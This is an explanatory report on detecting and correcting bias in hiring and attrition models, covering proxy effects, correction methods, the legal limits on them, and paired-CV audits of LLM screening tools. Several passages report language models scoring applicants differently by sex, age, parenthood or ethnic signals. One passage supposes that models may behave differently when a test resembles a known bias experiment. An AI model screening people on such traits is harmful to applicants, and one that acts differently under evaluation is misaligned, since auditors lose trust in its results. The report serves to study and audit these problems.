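A small gap in selection rates can be misleading when few people are selected. In another dataset, only 8.5% of employees had been promoted. RapidMiner's selection rates for men and women differed by half a percentage point, but it selected 29% of the women who deserved promotion and 13% of the men who did.

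### Audits of marital and parental status

Makhlouf and colleagues list marital status alongside age and gender among the typical inputs of hiring models, yet audits rarely measure its effect. New York's law requires results only by sex, race and ethnicity, and *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected published audits that cover those same groups. Vendors also tend to test only for these groups. Eightfold's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) reports that the company's matching model passed an independent audit, which covered gender and race or ethnicity.

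Hireloom's *Model Card — RetainIQ (v2.0, bias-mitigated)* (2026), a teaching example with invented data, is a rare case of a model card that reports a measurement for marital status. It gives an equalised-odds difference of 0.281 but includes only four divorced staff. For parental status, the best measurements still come from experiments with matched applications, which tested human recruiters rather than models.

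An employer therefore has to make these comparisons itself. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between selection rates of 40% and 50%, it needs about 390 people in each group, so comparing mothers, fathers, women without children and men without children would take more than 1,500. A large company can collect that many records for a common job within a year or two. A small one can reliably detect only much larger gaps, and its best alternative is to vary the number of children in each record and check whether the model's scores change.

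## Removing, replacing or adjusting the features

If an audit finds a gap between groups, the employer's least intrusive options are to delete the feature, delete its proxies too, or replace it with the working condition it may reflect. Other methods adjust the remaining features, constrain the model's training, or compare many models to find one with a smaller gap. Most of these need data on the protected characteristic, which can make a correction more effective but also legally riskier.

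### Why deletion shifts weight to proxies

A hypothetical hiring model predicts the rating, from 0 to 1, that managers would give each applicant after a year in the job:

y = a + bx + cz + e

Here x is years of experience, z is 1 for people aged 40 or over and 0 for younger people, and e is the part of the rating unrelated to either. Each year of experience adds 0.01 to the rating (b = 0.01), and being 40 or over lowers it by 0.10 (c = −0.10).

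If the employer deletes z and fits the model again, the new slope on experience is Cov(x, y)/Var(x), the covariance of experience and ratings divided by the variance of experience. Substituting the equation for y gives Cov(x, y) = b·Var(x) + c·Cov(x, z), so

new slope = b + c × Cov(x, z)/Var(x)

Suppose the staff are split evenly between two age groups, the older group has 15 more years of experience on average, and the variance of experience is 100. The covariance between age group and experience is 0.5 × 0.5 × 15 = 3.75. Dividing this by the variance gives 0.0375, so the slope on experience falls from 0.01 to 0.01 − 0.10 × 0.0375 = 0.00625.

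Each year of experience now adds over a third less to an applicant's score. Across the 15-year gap in experience, that lowers older applicants' scores by 0.056 on average, more than half the original penalty of 0.10. It also lowers the scores of people who did not receive the original penalty, such as a 38-year-old with 20 years' experience. If the penalty had been 0.30, the slope would have been negative, and the model would have lowered applicants' scores for each year of experience.

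*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) describes the same mechanism in the models that American courts use to assess defendants. If race is related to both postcode and missed court dates, a model that uses postcode but not race gives people from mostly Black areas higher risk scores, even if postcode itself has no effect on missed dates. Yang and Dobbie found that all the commonly used inputs were highly correlated with race.

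Deleting age still gives two applicants with the same experience the same score whatever their age, which removes the most obvious case of direct discrimination. If the deleted feature has zero covariance with the remaining features, their weights don't change.

### Deleting the proxies as well

The employer could also delete experience, but would lose a feature that predicts ratings among people of the same age. The Alan Turing Institute's *Attribute Removal (Fairness Through Unawareness)* warns of this loss and adds that finding every proxy is practically impossible in data with many features.

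A narrower approach is to look only for proxies that affect the score. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson) extends the idea of proxy use to linear regression, where a proxy can be a weighted combination of several columns. For example, five columns that each reveal little about age may together form a proxy for it.

The employer can then decide which proxies to delete by comparing people within each group, as described earlier. Graduation year and the size of a health plan are good candidates because they probably predict little about work once age and family are known. The case for keeping experience is stronger. Deleting proxies matters most when past decisions were biased, since Ceccon and colleagues found that biased labels did less damage as the strongest proxies were removed.

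### Replacing a personal feature with a working condition

A personal feature sometimes predicts resignations only because it is correlated with a working condition missing from the model. Suppose overtime raises the chance of leaving by 20 percentage points and marital status has no effect. If 50% of single staff and 20% of everyone else work overtime, the omitted-variable formula gives "single" a weight of 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 in a model without overtime. Once the employer adds overtime, that weight falls to zero, and the employer can remove "single" without making the predictions less accurate.

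In IBM's fictional dataset, 30.5% of employees who worked overtime left, compared with 10.4% of those who didn't. That gap is wider than the gap between single employees and everyone else. An employer with similar real data should fit the model with both features. If the weight on marital status hardly changes when overtime is added, overtime is a useful extra predictor but doesn't explain why single people leave more often.

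Travel, schedules and pay are other possible replacements. They are more practical because a manager can reduce someone's travel but can't change their marital status. But they can also be proxies. If a company pays mothers less, for example, including pay brings that bias into the model. It is safer to measure what the employer imposes, such as rota changes at short notice, than what the employee accepts, because a feature like "refused weekend shifts" largely measures childcare duties for some staff.

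Replacing personal features with job conditions works less well in a hiring model. Everyone who applies for a job faces the same hours, travel and pay, so these conditions can't help the model distinguish between applicants. The employer can instead publish the hours and ask every applicant whether they can work them. This may still disadvantage mothers, but the employer only has to defend the hours, rather than a guess about each woman's family.

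### Estimating the age effect and then neutralising it

*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes a way to keep a feature such as experience without letting it act as a proxy for a protected characteristic. The employer first fits the model with the protected characteristic included, so that the weight on experience does not also reflect its correlation with that characteristic. The employer then scores everyone using the characteristic's average value.

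In the hiring example the average of z is 0.5, so every applicant's score is a + 0.01x − 0.05. Experience keeps its full weight of 0.01, and an applicant's own age doesn't affect their score. Pope and Sydnor illustrated the method with data from the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, which American states use to identify unemployed people who may need help finding work. They concluded that the method can eliminate proxy effects and preserve accuracy better than deleting the contentious features.

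Tree-based models need a small change, because a tree that splits at z > 0.4 would treat everyone with z = 0.5 as older. The employer should calculate each person's score twice, once with z = 0 and once with z = 1, and average the two scores using the same weights for everyone.

The method removes bias in the labels that applies equally to everyone in a group. If managers rate everyone over 40 lower by the same amount, the weight on z absorbs the difference. But the method can't remove bias that works through another feature. Suppose managers rate all part-time staff 0.10 lower, including men, because they associate part-time work with mothers. Sex has no weight once part-time work is in the model, so setting sex to its average changes nothing. If 60% of women and 40% of men work part time, women still score 0.02 lower on average. To fix this, the employer has to correct the ratings or predict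 something else.

A complete ban on protected features would also rule out this method, because the model needs them during training. IZA World of Labor (2021) reports that some governments have made it unlawful to include gender, age or ethnicity in models that assess jobseekers. Such a ban can leave the proxy effect in place.

### Removing the correlation from the other features

Another approach changes the features themselves. Fairlearn, an open-source library for measuring and reducing unfairness in models, has a tool called CorrelationRemover. For each remaining column it estimates how much the values change with the protected characteristic, and then subtracts that part:

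adjusted x = x − w × (z − average z)

In the hiring example w is 15, the gap in average experience. An older applicant with 25 years' experience gets an adjusted value of 17.5, and so does a younger applicant with 10. A model trained on the adjusted column gives both the same score. The four versions of the model treat older applicants as follows:

| Version | Older minus younger, on average | Older minus younger, same experience |
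|---|---|---|
| Age in the model | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| Age deleted | +0.094 | 0 |
| Pope and Sydnor's method | +0.15 | 0 |
| Correlation removed | 0 | −0.15 |

Removing the correlation equalises the group averages, but an older applicant now scores 0.15 below a younger one with identical experience, a larger penalty than in the original model. This happens because older people have more experience on average and the method removes that advantage. The adjustment would instead raise scores for a group with less of the valued feature, so the employer has to check the direction of the correction before using it.

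Fairlearn's *Preprocessing* guide warns that the tool removes only linear relationships and suits linear models best. Suppose younger staff have 5 to 15 years' experience and older staff have 10 to 40. The adjustment brings both groups' average to 17.5, but the younger group's values then range from 12.5 to 22.5 and the older group's from 2.5 to 32.5. A decision tree could still identify anyone below 12.5 or above 22.5 as older.

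### The RetainIQ exercise

Hireloom's teaching example, RetainIQ, applies this tool to a logistic regression on IBM's fictional employee dataset. The test set has 294 employees, 47 of whom left.

| | Original model | Correlation with age removed |
|---|---|---|
| Equalised-odds difference, 40 and over | 0.369 | 0.045 |
| Leavers aged 40 or over found | 44% | 69% |
| All leavers found | 68% | 70% |
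| Flagged people who left | 38% | 41% |

The improvement depends on very few people. The model card gives counts of 16 for people aged 40 or over and four for divorced people. These must be counts of leavers, because a fifth of the IBM file would contain about 65 divorced employees. The original model therefore found 7 of the 16 older leavers, and the new one found 11. The total number found rose only from 32 to 33, so the new model found three fewer leavers under 40. With only 16 older leavers, the share of such leavers the new model can find could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 89%.

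The equalised-odds difference for marital status remained at 0.281. This figure is hardly more reliable, because that group's rate would change by 25 points if the model identified one more divorced leaver. When the developers removed correlation with age, gender and marital status together, the gender gap grew from 0.033 to 0.137. The gap can grow because the tool equalises the average inputs of each group, not the model's error rates, but in a test set of this size the change could also come from only two or three women.

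The card's claim that the age-only version loses no accuracy is fair at the cut-off it used. However, a measure of precision across all cut-offs fell from 0.588 to 0.534, so an employer that flagged a different number of people might get worse results.

RetainIQ also needs each employee's age every time it calculates a score. Fairlearn's tool uses the age column to adjust the person's other features, then drops it, so an employer can't honestly call the model blind to age. The *Cline* case established that US federal law allows employers to favour older workers, so a correction that gets more of them a retention bonus is probably safe, but one that lowers an older applicant's score, as in the hiring example, is not. In New York or the EU, younger employees who lose an offer because of the correction could also complain.

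A more serious problem is that the corrected model still takes gender and marital status as inputs. If a company used it to award bonuses in the United States, a woman's chance of getting one would depend partly on her sex, which Title VII forbids. The company could not defend itself by showing that the measured gap between the sexes was small.

### Constraining the training or the cut-offs

Training normally minimizes a model's errors. Constrained training also keeps the gap between groups, in selection rates or error rates, below a limit such as 5 percentage points. One common algorithm trains a model, measures the gap, gives more weight to the mistakes that widen it and trains again. The employer has to choose which gap to limit, because a model usually can't equalize both selection rates and error rates.

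This method needs protected data only while the employer builds the model. In Tessl's documentation of Fairlearn, the training function takes the sensitive features but the prediction function doesn't. Some of these algorithms produce a mixture of models and pick one at random for each prediction, so the same applicant could pass one time and fail the next. An employer that has to explain a rejection should choose a single fixed model.

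A cruder approach sets a different cut-off for each group after training. *A Multi-Stage Framework for Bias Detection and Mitigation in AI-Driven Recruitment Systems* (Assafuah, Turner and colleagues, 2026) combines this with adjustments to the data and the training. The combination raised the lowest impact ratio from 0.19 to at least 0.80 and reduced accuracy by at most 4.2 points. However, the tests used 1994 census records with income as the outcome, so the results don't show how the system would perform on job applications.

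The paper also describes 0.80 as the legal threshold and makes it a strict requirement of the system. That figure is only a rule of thumb, and Title VII forbids using different cut-offs by race or sex.

### Choosing features for accuracy and fairness together

Alsaleem and Hasan try to deal with bias before training the final model. Starting from their ranking of the features in the IBM file, they train preliminary models on sets of features and reject any set for which the share of leavers the model identifies differs between groups by more than 0.05. This left 27 features, which they used to train six kinds of model. The best, a logistic regression with its own fairness penalty, had a reported accuracy of 96% and a gap of 0.005.

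These results don't establish that the method works. The researchers didn't compare their models with ones trained on all the features, so the gaps might have been just as small without the method. The fairness penalty alone could explain the best result. The researchers don't list the features they dropped, so a reader can't tell whether marital status is still in the model. They examined gender and marital status but report a single gap for each model.

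The reported accuracy raises further doubts. If π is the share of employees who leave, R the share of leavers found and P the share of flagged people who leave, then

accuracy = 1 − π × [(1 − R) + R × (1 − P)/P]

The boosted model has a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.79. If these scores are for leavers, who make up 16% of the data, its accuracy should be about 93%, but the study reports 88%. Four other models show similar discrepancies. All five results would roughly fit if precision and recall were averaged over leavers and stayers, but the best model's figures would not. The researchers may have calculated that model's scores differently.

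An accuracy of 96% is also surprisingly high. The paper's own review cites an earlier study in which the best of three models, logistic regression, reached 87.4%. Adding a fairness constraint and removing features would normally lower accuracy a little, so a rise of almost nine points suggests that information about the outcome may have leaked into the training.

Even if the calculations were correct, the test set would be too small for a limit of 0.05. As in the earlier audit of models built on this file, correctly identifying one more woman could shift the result by more than 0.05, enough to change whether a set of features passes. Checking fairness while choosing features is reasonable, but it needs thousands of records and a comparison model.

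### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Overlapping features allow many models to reach nearly the same accuracy in different ways, and these models may select different people. An employer can use this freedom to look for one with a smaller gap:

1. Decide how to measure the model's usefulness and how much of it the employer would give up, for instance one percentage point of leavers found.
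2. Train many versions with different features, settings and types of model, without protected characteristics as inputs.
3. Discard those that fall short on usefulness and compare the impact ratios of the rest.
4. Test the chosen version on records that played no part in the search.

The last step guards against choosing a version that scored well by luck. If an employer compared 200 versions that all had a true impact ratio of 0.80, and each measurement had an independent random error of about 0.06, the best version would appear to have a ratio of about 0.96. Real versions share much of their data, so their errors are correlated and the overestimate is usually smaller, but the best version's measured ratio will still tend to be too high.

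*Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* discusses how the law should compare models that rely on proxies to different degrees. When two models produce the same result, it is easy to choose the one that relies less on proxies. The choice is harder when the results are only comparable, and the article suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop limits on how much proxy power a model may have. Under its approach, claimants would have to find the better alternative, provided they can get the data to test it.

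*Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (Kim and Eisler, 2026) argues that the US law on indirect discrimination suits algorithms better than human decisions, because anyone with access to an algorithm can run it again with different inputs. A claimant can show exactly what would happen without employment gaps, but can't do the same with a manager's overall impression. Kim and Eisler think claims fail mainly because people can't see the systems that reject them.

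Their argument applies better to an automatic filter than to an attrition score. If managers read the scores and then decide who gets a bonus, rerunning the model doesn't reproduce their decisions. But the employer has the model, the records and the list of people who got a bonus, so it can look for alternatives far more easily than an employee can. It would be sensible to do so before a dispute arises.

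### How far the law lets an employer correct a model

The methods differ in when they use protected data:

| Method | To build or choose the model | To score each person |
|---|---|---|
| Delete or replace the feature | Only to check the result | No |
| Delete proxies | To find them | No |
| Pope and Sydnor's method | Yes | No |
| Remove correlation | Yes | Yes |
| Constrain training | Yes | No |
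| Different cut-offs for each group | Yes | Yes |
| Search for an alternative | To compare the versions | No |

American law is strictest about methods that use race or sex to score each person. In the 1980s, public employment offices ranked many jobseekers' aptitude scores only against those of people of the same race, so the same raw score could rank differently depending on race. Congress banned this in 1991. When selecting people for jobs or promotion, employers may not adjust test scores, use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results" based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

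The Supreme Court has not decided whether a model's score counts as a test under this ban. If the score does count, removing correlation with sex from each applicant's features is hard to distinguish from adjusting the score. The ban doesn't list age or marital status and doesn't cover retention bonuses, but the ordinary rules against direct discrimination still apply to them.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerns corrections that an employer makes after seeing the results. The city of New Haven gave firefighters an exam for promotion, and Black candidates passed at little more than half the rate of white candidates. Fearing a lawsuit, the city threw out the results, and 17 white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them five to four, holding that an employer can take such a step only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable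 for indirect discrimination. A large gap in pass rates wasn't enough. The city also needed strong evidence that the exam was unrelated to the job or that the city had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller gap, and it had none.

The Court added that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Supporters of constrained training can rely on this passage because the employer fixes the formula before anyone applies, every applicant is scored with the same formula, and nobody loses a result they had already earned. An employer that reruns its model after seeing the shortlist is in a much weaker position.

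Opponents reply that a formula chosen because it raises one group's results is still a decision based on race or sex. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, support fairness corrections but warn that courts will probably treat many of them as "algorithmic affirmative action". In the university admissions cases they discuss, courts rejected fixed numerical weights for race, regardless of purpose. Those cases bind public bodies most directly, but the objection may also influence how courts read Title VII.

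In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) would let a model use every predictive feature, including membership of a protected group, and pursue equality through the decisions based on its predictions. For private companies, their argument depends on regulators being able to inspect the data, the training and the decision rule. Few employers disclose that much, and the policy might require different cut-offs for different groups, which are unlawful in American hiring.

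On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's approach to indirect discrimination is unconstitutional because it pushes employers towards decisions based on race. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the office would presume common selection methods are job-related and require claimants to propose an alternative that serves the employer equally well. Under these rules, the warehouse company in the earlier example could keep employment gaps in its model, because the version without them found 70% of leavers instead of 71%.

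Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reject this reasoning in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They point out that the ban is in the text of Title VII, which doesn't require equal results, and that the opinion contains no evidence that the ban forces employers to discriminate. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, also defends the ban in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She stresses that the legal test for any screening tool is whether it measures what the job requires.

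The replies are stronger on the statute than on the constitutional question, because Congress wrote the three-step test into the statute in 1991. It is uncertain how the present Supreme Court would rule on the constitutional question. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the DOJ's opinion doesn't eliminate private claims or claims under state law.

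Employers therefore face pressure from both sides. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion could make it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintended bias. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advises employers to review any policy that uses protected characteristics in employment decisions. An employer would do better to keep measuring the gaps than to stop testing, while recording a job-related reason for each change and avoiding the use of anyone's race or sex to calculate their score.

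EU law also restricts automatic preferences. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule in Bremen that always preferred a woman to an equally qualified man in grades where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that allowed exceptions based on an individual man's circumstances. A model that automatically gives women a lower cut-off would probably be unlawful under these rulings.

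### Choosing a change for each feature

The least intrusive change that works is usually the easiest to defend. The table below gives a starting point. The employer should repeat the proxy tests and the audit after every change.

| Feature | Model for retention offers | Hiring model | Proxies to examine next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marital status | Delete; test overtime, travel and schedule as replacements | Delete | Stock options, tax class, spouse's health cover |
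| Number of children | Delete; measure short-notice rota changes instead | Delete; ask all applicants whether they can work the published hours | Size of health plan, parental leave, part-time work |
| Age | Delete; consider Pope and Sydnor's method if experience picks up an age penalty | The same, and never lower a score because of the applicant's age | Graduation year, total experience, pension status |
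| Work-permit status | Delete; keep expiry dates in a separate system for legal checks | Delete; check the right to work and any need for sponsorship separately | Citizenship, blank expiry dates, country of education |

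## Testing tools that read CVs

Most of the changes described so far begin with deleting a column of data, which isn't possible when a hiring tool uses a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate more text. The employer gives the tool a CV, a job advert and instructions, and it produces a score, a verdict or a ranking. No setting shows how much weight it gives to a word like "married", so to find out whether a personal detail matters, the employer has to change it in the text and see whether the result changes.

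The details are scattered through the CV, and many of them also contain information about the applicant's work:

| Text in the CV | What it may reveal | What a matched version should keep |
|---|---|---|
| "BSc, 1994" | Age | The degree and the relevant experience |
| No job between 2021 and 2022 | Parental leave, illness or unemployment | The length and date of the gap |
| "Parental leave, 12 months" | Parenthood | A 12-month gap with another stated reason |
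| Treasurer of a school parents' association | Parenthood | The same role at a sports club |
| Fluent Tagalog | Ethnic or national origin | Another language the job doesn't need |
| "Work permit valid until 2029" | Foreign citizenship | The right to do the job without sponsorship |

A first name can indicate age. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Name Age Perception on Job Recommendations in LLMs*, tested six models with 117 American names and found that the models favoured older-sounding names for senior jobs. An auditor who compares Dorothy with Jayden is therefore changing the implied age as well as the implied sex.

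### The paired-CV test

In a paired-CV test, an auditor submits CVs that differ in one signal and compares the results, as researchers have done with human employers. The test doesn't require access to the vendor's code, which many employers lack. Barcelona's employment agency, for example, could not find out how its search platform ranked candidates, according to Galdón-Clavell.

1. Use the same model version, prompt, job advert and cut-off as in real hiring.
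2. Write base CVs for borderline candidates, so that scores can move in either direction.
3. Make matched versions of each. For parenthood, write four: a woman's and a man's, each with either the parents' association or the sports club.
4. Submit the versions separately and in random order. If the tool compares candidates side by side, run each comparison twice with the positions swapped.
5. Repeat each request several times, and vary the wording of the CV, the signal and the advert.
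6. Add two controls: unchanged copies, which show how much results vary by chance, and copies without a required qualification, which should score lower.
7. Compare the versions of each CV with one another, by score and by shortlisting, and analyse sex and parenthood together.

Suppose an employer tests a tool with 200 base CVs and shortlists everyone who scores at least 70 out of 100:

| | Parents' association | Sports club | Difference |
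|---|---|---|---|
| Women's average score | 70.8 | 73.2 | −2.4 |
| Men's average score | 73.0 | 72.6 | +0.4 |
| Women shortlisted | 100 of 200 | 120 of 200 | −20 |
| Men shortlisted | 118 of 200 | 116 of 200 | +2 |

With the sexes combined, parenthood lowers the score by only one point. But mothers lose 2.4 points while fathers gain 0.4. To check whether chance could explain this contrast, the auditor calculates for each base CV

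d = (mother − woman without children) − (father − man without children)

The average of d is −2.8. If the standard deviation of d is 12, the standard error is 12/√200 = 0.85, and the average is 3.3 standard errors below zero. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance.

For shortlisting, only the CVs whose two versions get different verdicts matter. Say 30 of the women's CVs pass only with the sports club and 10 pass only with the parents' association. Then

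z = (30 − 10)/√(30 + 10) = 3.2

The earlier formula for two separate groups would give only 2.0, because it doesn't account for both versions describing the same candidate. This extra precision is the main advantage of pairing. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes research in which impact ratios were too imprecise to support strong conclusions, so the researchers developed paired experiments. The impact ratio for mothers in the example is 100/120 = 0.83, which would pass the four-fifths rule.

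If resubmitting unchanged CVs alters 16 of 200 verdicts, eight in each direction, some of the 40 changed verdicts are probably random. But random variation wouldn't explain why three times as many of the 40 go against mothers as in their favour.

### Why order, wording and repetition matter

Running each CV once isn't enough, even with the model's "temperature", which controls the randomness of its output, set to zero. Many auditors test this way. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested models on Japanese CVs at a temperature of zero. In one part of the experiment, the women's and men's versions were identical, yet about 17% of the pairs got different scores.

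The order in which a model sees two CVs can affect its choice more than the candidates' qualifications do. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave four models pairs of CVs in which one candidate was clearly better qualified. Two, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose the better candidate less than half the time when that candidate's CV came first. An auditor who always put the mother's CV first could mistake this effect for a motherhood penalty.

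The wording of a CV or job advert can also change the result. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) found that rewriting a CV without changing the candidate's competence reversed many decisions. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models gave women lower scores when the advert used "agentic" language, which stresses qualities such as ambition and independence. The effect was no longer significant when the models saw only the job title.

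The auditor also has to measure the outcome the employer uses. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire women but recommended lower pay for them. An audit of hiring alone would miss the difference in pay.

### Faults that can mislead an audit

Age is the hardest signal to isolate, because moving a graduation date from 2014 to 1994 also adds either 20 years of work or a 20-year gap to the CV. One solution is to keep the last ten years identical and give the older candidate an earlier career in an unrelated field. In a second older version, the candidate could start the same degree at 38, so that other dates show their age but their relevant career is no longer than the younger candidate's. If both older versions score below the younger candidate's CV, age becomes a more likely explanation.

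*Minimal But Conditional* (2026) shows how easily flaws in the way test CVs are built can produce a false finding. In tests of three models, the only systematic preference was for candidates who appeared more experienced, and most of it came from how the CVs were built. The modest effect that remained appeared when the prompt was casual.

*PopResume* (2026) separates the part of a gap between groups that comes from job-related qualifications from the part that comes from demographic proxies. This is useful when realistic CVs differ in both, but the auditor still has to decide which qualifications the job needs. If the auditor counts uninterrupted employment as a qualification, a penalty for parental leave will appear justified.

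An audit can miss an effect if the base CV already scores near the maximum. If it scores 98 out of 100, a signal worth five points can add only two. Pass/fail verdicts can also hide changes. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, the average score from the model MiniMax-M3 fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. An audit of those verdicts would also have missed any effect of parenthood that was no larger than the effect of removing the three qualifications.

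In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025), models were less likely to select candidates who declined to disclose whether they had a disability than candidates who said they had none. A CV without a right-to-work statement may be at a similar disadvantage, so an auditor shouldn't assume it is a neutral baseline. The audit should compare CVs from a citizen, a permit holder who needs no sponsorship, an applicant who needs sponsorship and an applicant who doesn't mention the subject.

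When an auditor submits two CVs that differ only in the name, a model may not respond as it would in ordinary use, because the pair resembles a well-known kind of discrimination experiment. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that models which had seemed unbiased became biased once the prompt included realistic hiring context. The largest gap was 11%, in favour of interviewing Black candidates. This doesn't prove that the models had recognised the simpler test, since the extra context could have changed their answers for other reasons. Either way, the auditor should use the employer's real prompt and submit the two CVs in separate conversations.

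### What recent experiments found about age

In June 2024, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write nearly 40,000 CVs for 54 occupations and then score each one from 1 to 100 (*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, 2025). Most of the CVs were for 32 women's and men's names. The candidates the model invented for women's names were on average 1.6 years younger than those for men's names and had 0.9 years less experience.

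Older candidates got higher scores, especially if they were men, while young women scored higher than young men. The effects were small. After accounting for occupation and name, each extra year of age added about 0.04 points, so a 30-year difference added about 1.2 points. Average scores were in the mid-90s, which left little room for a larger effect.

The study shows that the model associates women with youth, but it is weaker evidence about how a screening tool would treat a real applicant's age. Because the model wrote the CVs itself and presumably gave older candidates more experience, the experiment can't show how the model would score a 30-year-old and a 55-year-old with the same relevant experience.

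Experiments since then have found effects in different directions. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compared base models, which only predict text, with versions that had gone through post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. Post-training shifted results against older applicants by 3.8% when models compared two candidates, and by 0.075 on a ten-point scale when they rated one candidate at a time.

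Even a small shift can matter if many employers' models share it. In the test with single candidates, the rate of "systemic exclusion", in which every model rejects an applicant, ranged from 0.4% to 0.9% for base models and from 47% to 55% for post-trained ones. The small age effect cannot explain most of that rise, whose causes may include closer agreement about qualifications. But the range also widened from half a percentage point to eight points, so a group that the models mark down slightly can face a larger disadvantage.

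*BiasLab* (2026) found that nine of ten models favoured older workers. However, it asked them to rate general statements about whether organisations benefit more from hiring younger or older people. A model can reject a statement that favours younger people and still give an older person's CV a lower score. Pursuit's *Over 45 and looking for a job?* reports another study that found age bias in AI hiring. These results don't show that language models generally penalise or favour older applicants, so an employer has to test its own tool.

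### Women, mothers and married applicants

Tests for sex bias are much more common, and many now find an advantage for women. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) tested 20 models trained to follow instructions and nine that were not. All 20 favoured women over otherwise identical men. This training made the advantage about five times as large, but also made the models far more responsive to qualifications.

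Hoffstedde and colleagues also found higher scores for women's names in Japan, where men hold most management jobs. They put 12 women's and 12 men's names on 60 CVs and had five models score them. CVs with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. The effect was clear for four models but not statistically significant for Llama 3.3 70B.

The format of a test affects its result. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* found a gap between the sexes when models chose between two candidates but not when they scored each one alone. *Minimal But Conditional* found very small effects of sex and race, even after the researchers weakened the candidates and added language about cultural fit to provoke bias. The study's control confirmed that the models responded to real differences in candidate quality, so the effects are unlikely to be small just because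 the test was too insensitive.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) ran 24,024 paired tests on each of 14 models and found that the direction of hiring bias reversed between older and newer generations. An employer therefore has to repeat bias testing whenever the vendor changes the model.

A tool that favours women's names can still treat mothers unfairly. It could, for example, add two points for a woman's name and deduct five for parental leave. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a similar split by sex and race in an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious CVs, where leading models favoured women overall but put Black men at a disadvantage.

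The evidence on parenthood itself is limited and old. NYU's *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring* reports an experiment where early versions of ChatGPT and Claude sorted CVs into job categories. Gaps for maternity or paternity leave led both models to misplace CVs, Claude more often, while race and sex did not. Such errors could keep a CV from a recruiter, but they aren't the same as rejecting an applicant for being a parent. Newer experiments have mostly varied names, so they reveal little about how current models treat a parental-leave gap.

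The closest evidence on marital status comes from ordinary text generation. *Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025) examined what models wrote about people with South Asian identities. The generated texts tended to associate marriage with virtue and being single with failure, especially for women. Differences by number of children were small and inconsistent. The marriage findings are a reason to include marital status in a paired test where applicants usually put it on their CVs, but they don't show that a model would reject single applicants.

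### Nationality, languages and permits

Direct evidence on visa status is just as scarce. In *The Silicon Ceiling*, Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write CVs and found signs of immigrant status in those for Asian and Hispanic names. This part of the study did not test whether a permit would lower an applicant's score.

The evidence on languages is better. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote one CV without a name for each of 100 jobs in Singapore, including small weaknesses so that scores would not cluster at the maximum. They then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with women or men from four ethnic groups, and gave the resulting 4,100 CVs to 18 models.

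CVs with signals of Chinese and Caucasian men generally did best, and those with signals of Malay and Indian women did worst. When models scored candidates for a shortlist, men's versions ranked above women's in all four ethnic groups, whereas tests that use names usually find the reverse. This may be partly because the signals weren't equally relevant to work. A robotics club on a man's CV may suggest technical skill, while baking on a woman's usually doesn't. Changing only the stated language is a cleaner test, because none of the adverts required a particular language. When four models were tested this way, the Chinese-associated version won most often in every model.

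Surnames had less effect in the study by Roy and colleagues, which found no statistically significant overall difference between surnames associated with India's protected castes and tribes and other surnames. Individual pairs could still differ sharply. After the researchers removed two qualifications from a CV, one model scored two versions with different surnames at 55 and 78, although both had scored 85 before. Large differences occurred in both directions, so a single pair can neither prove bias nor rule it out.

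### Auditing one applicant's decision

A paired test shows how a tool treats a type of applicant. Per-decision counterfactual auditing asks whether a personal detail changed the result for a particular person. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, calculates

Δ = s(x) − s(x′)

where s(x) is the applicant's score and s(x′) is the score after the auditor sets the protected characteristics and their known proxies to a baseline, meant to represent the advantaged group. The audit flags the decision if the two scores fall on different sides of the cut-off. With a cut-off of 60, for example, an applicant who scores 56 and would score 63 after the change has a Δ of −7, and a person should review the rejection.

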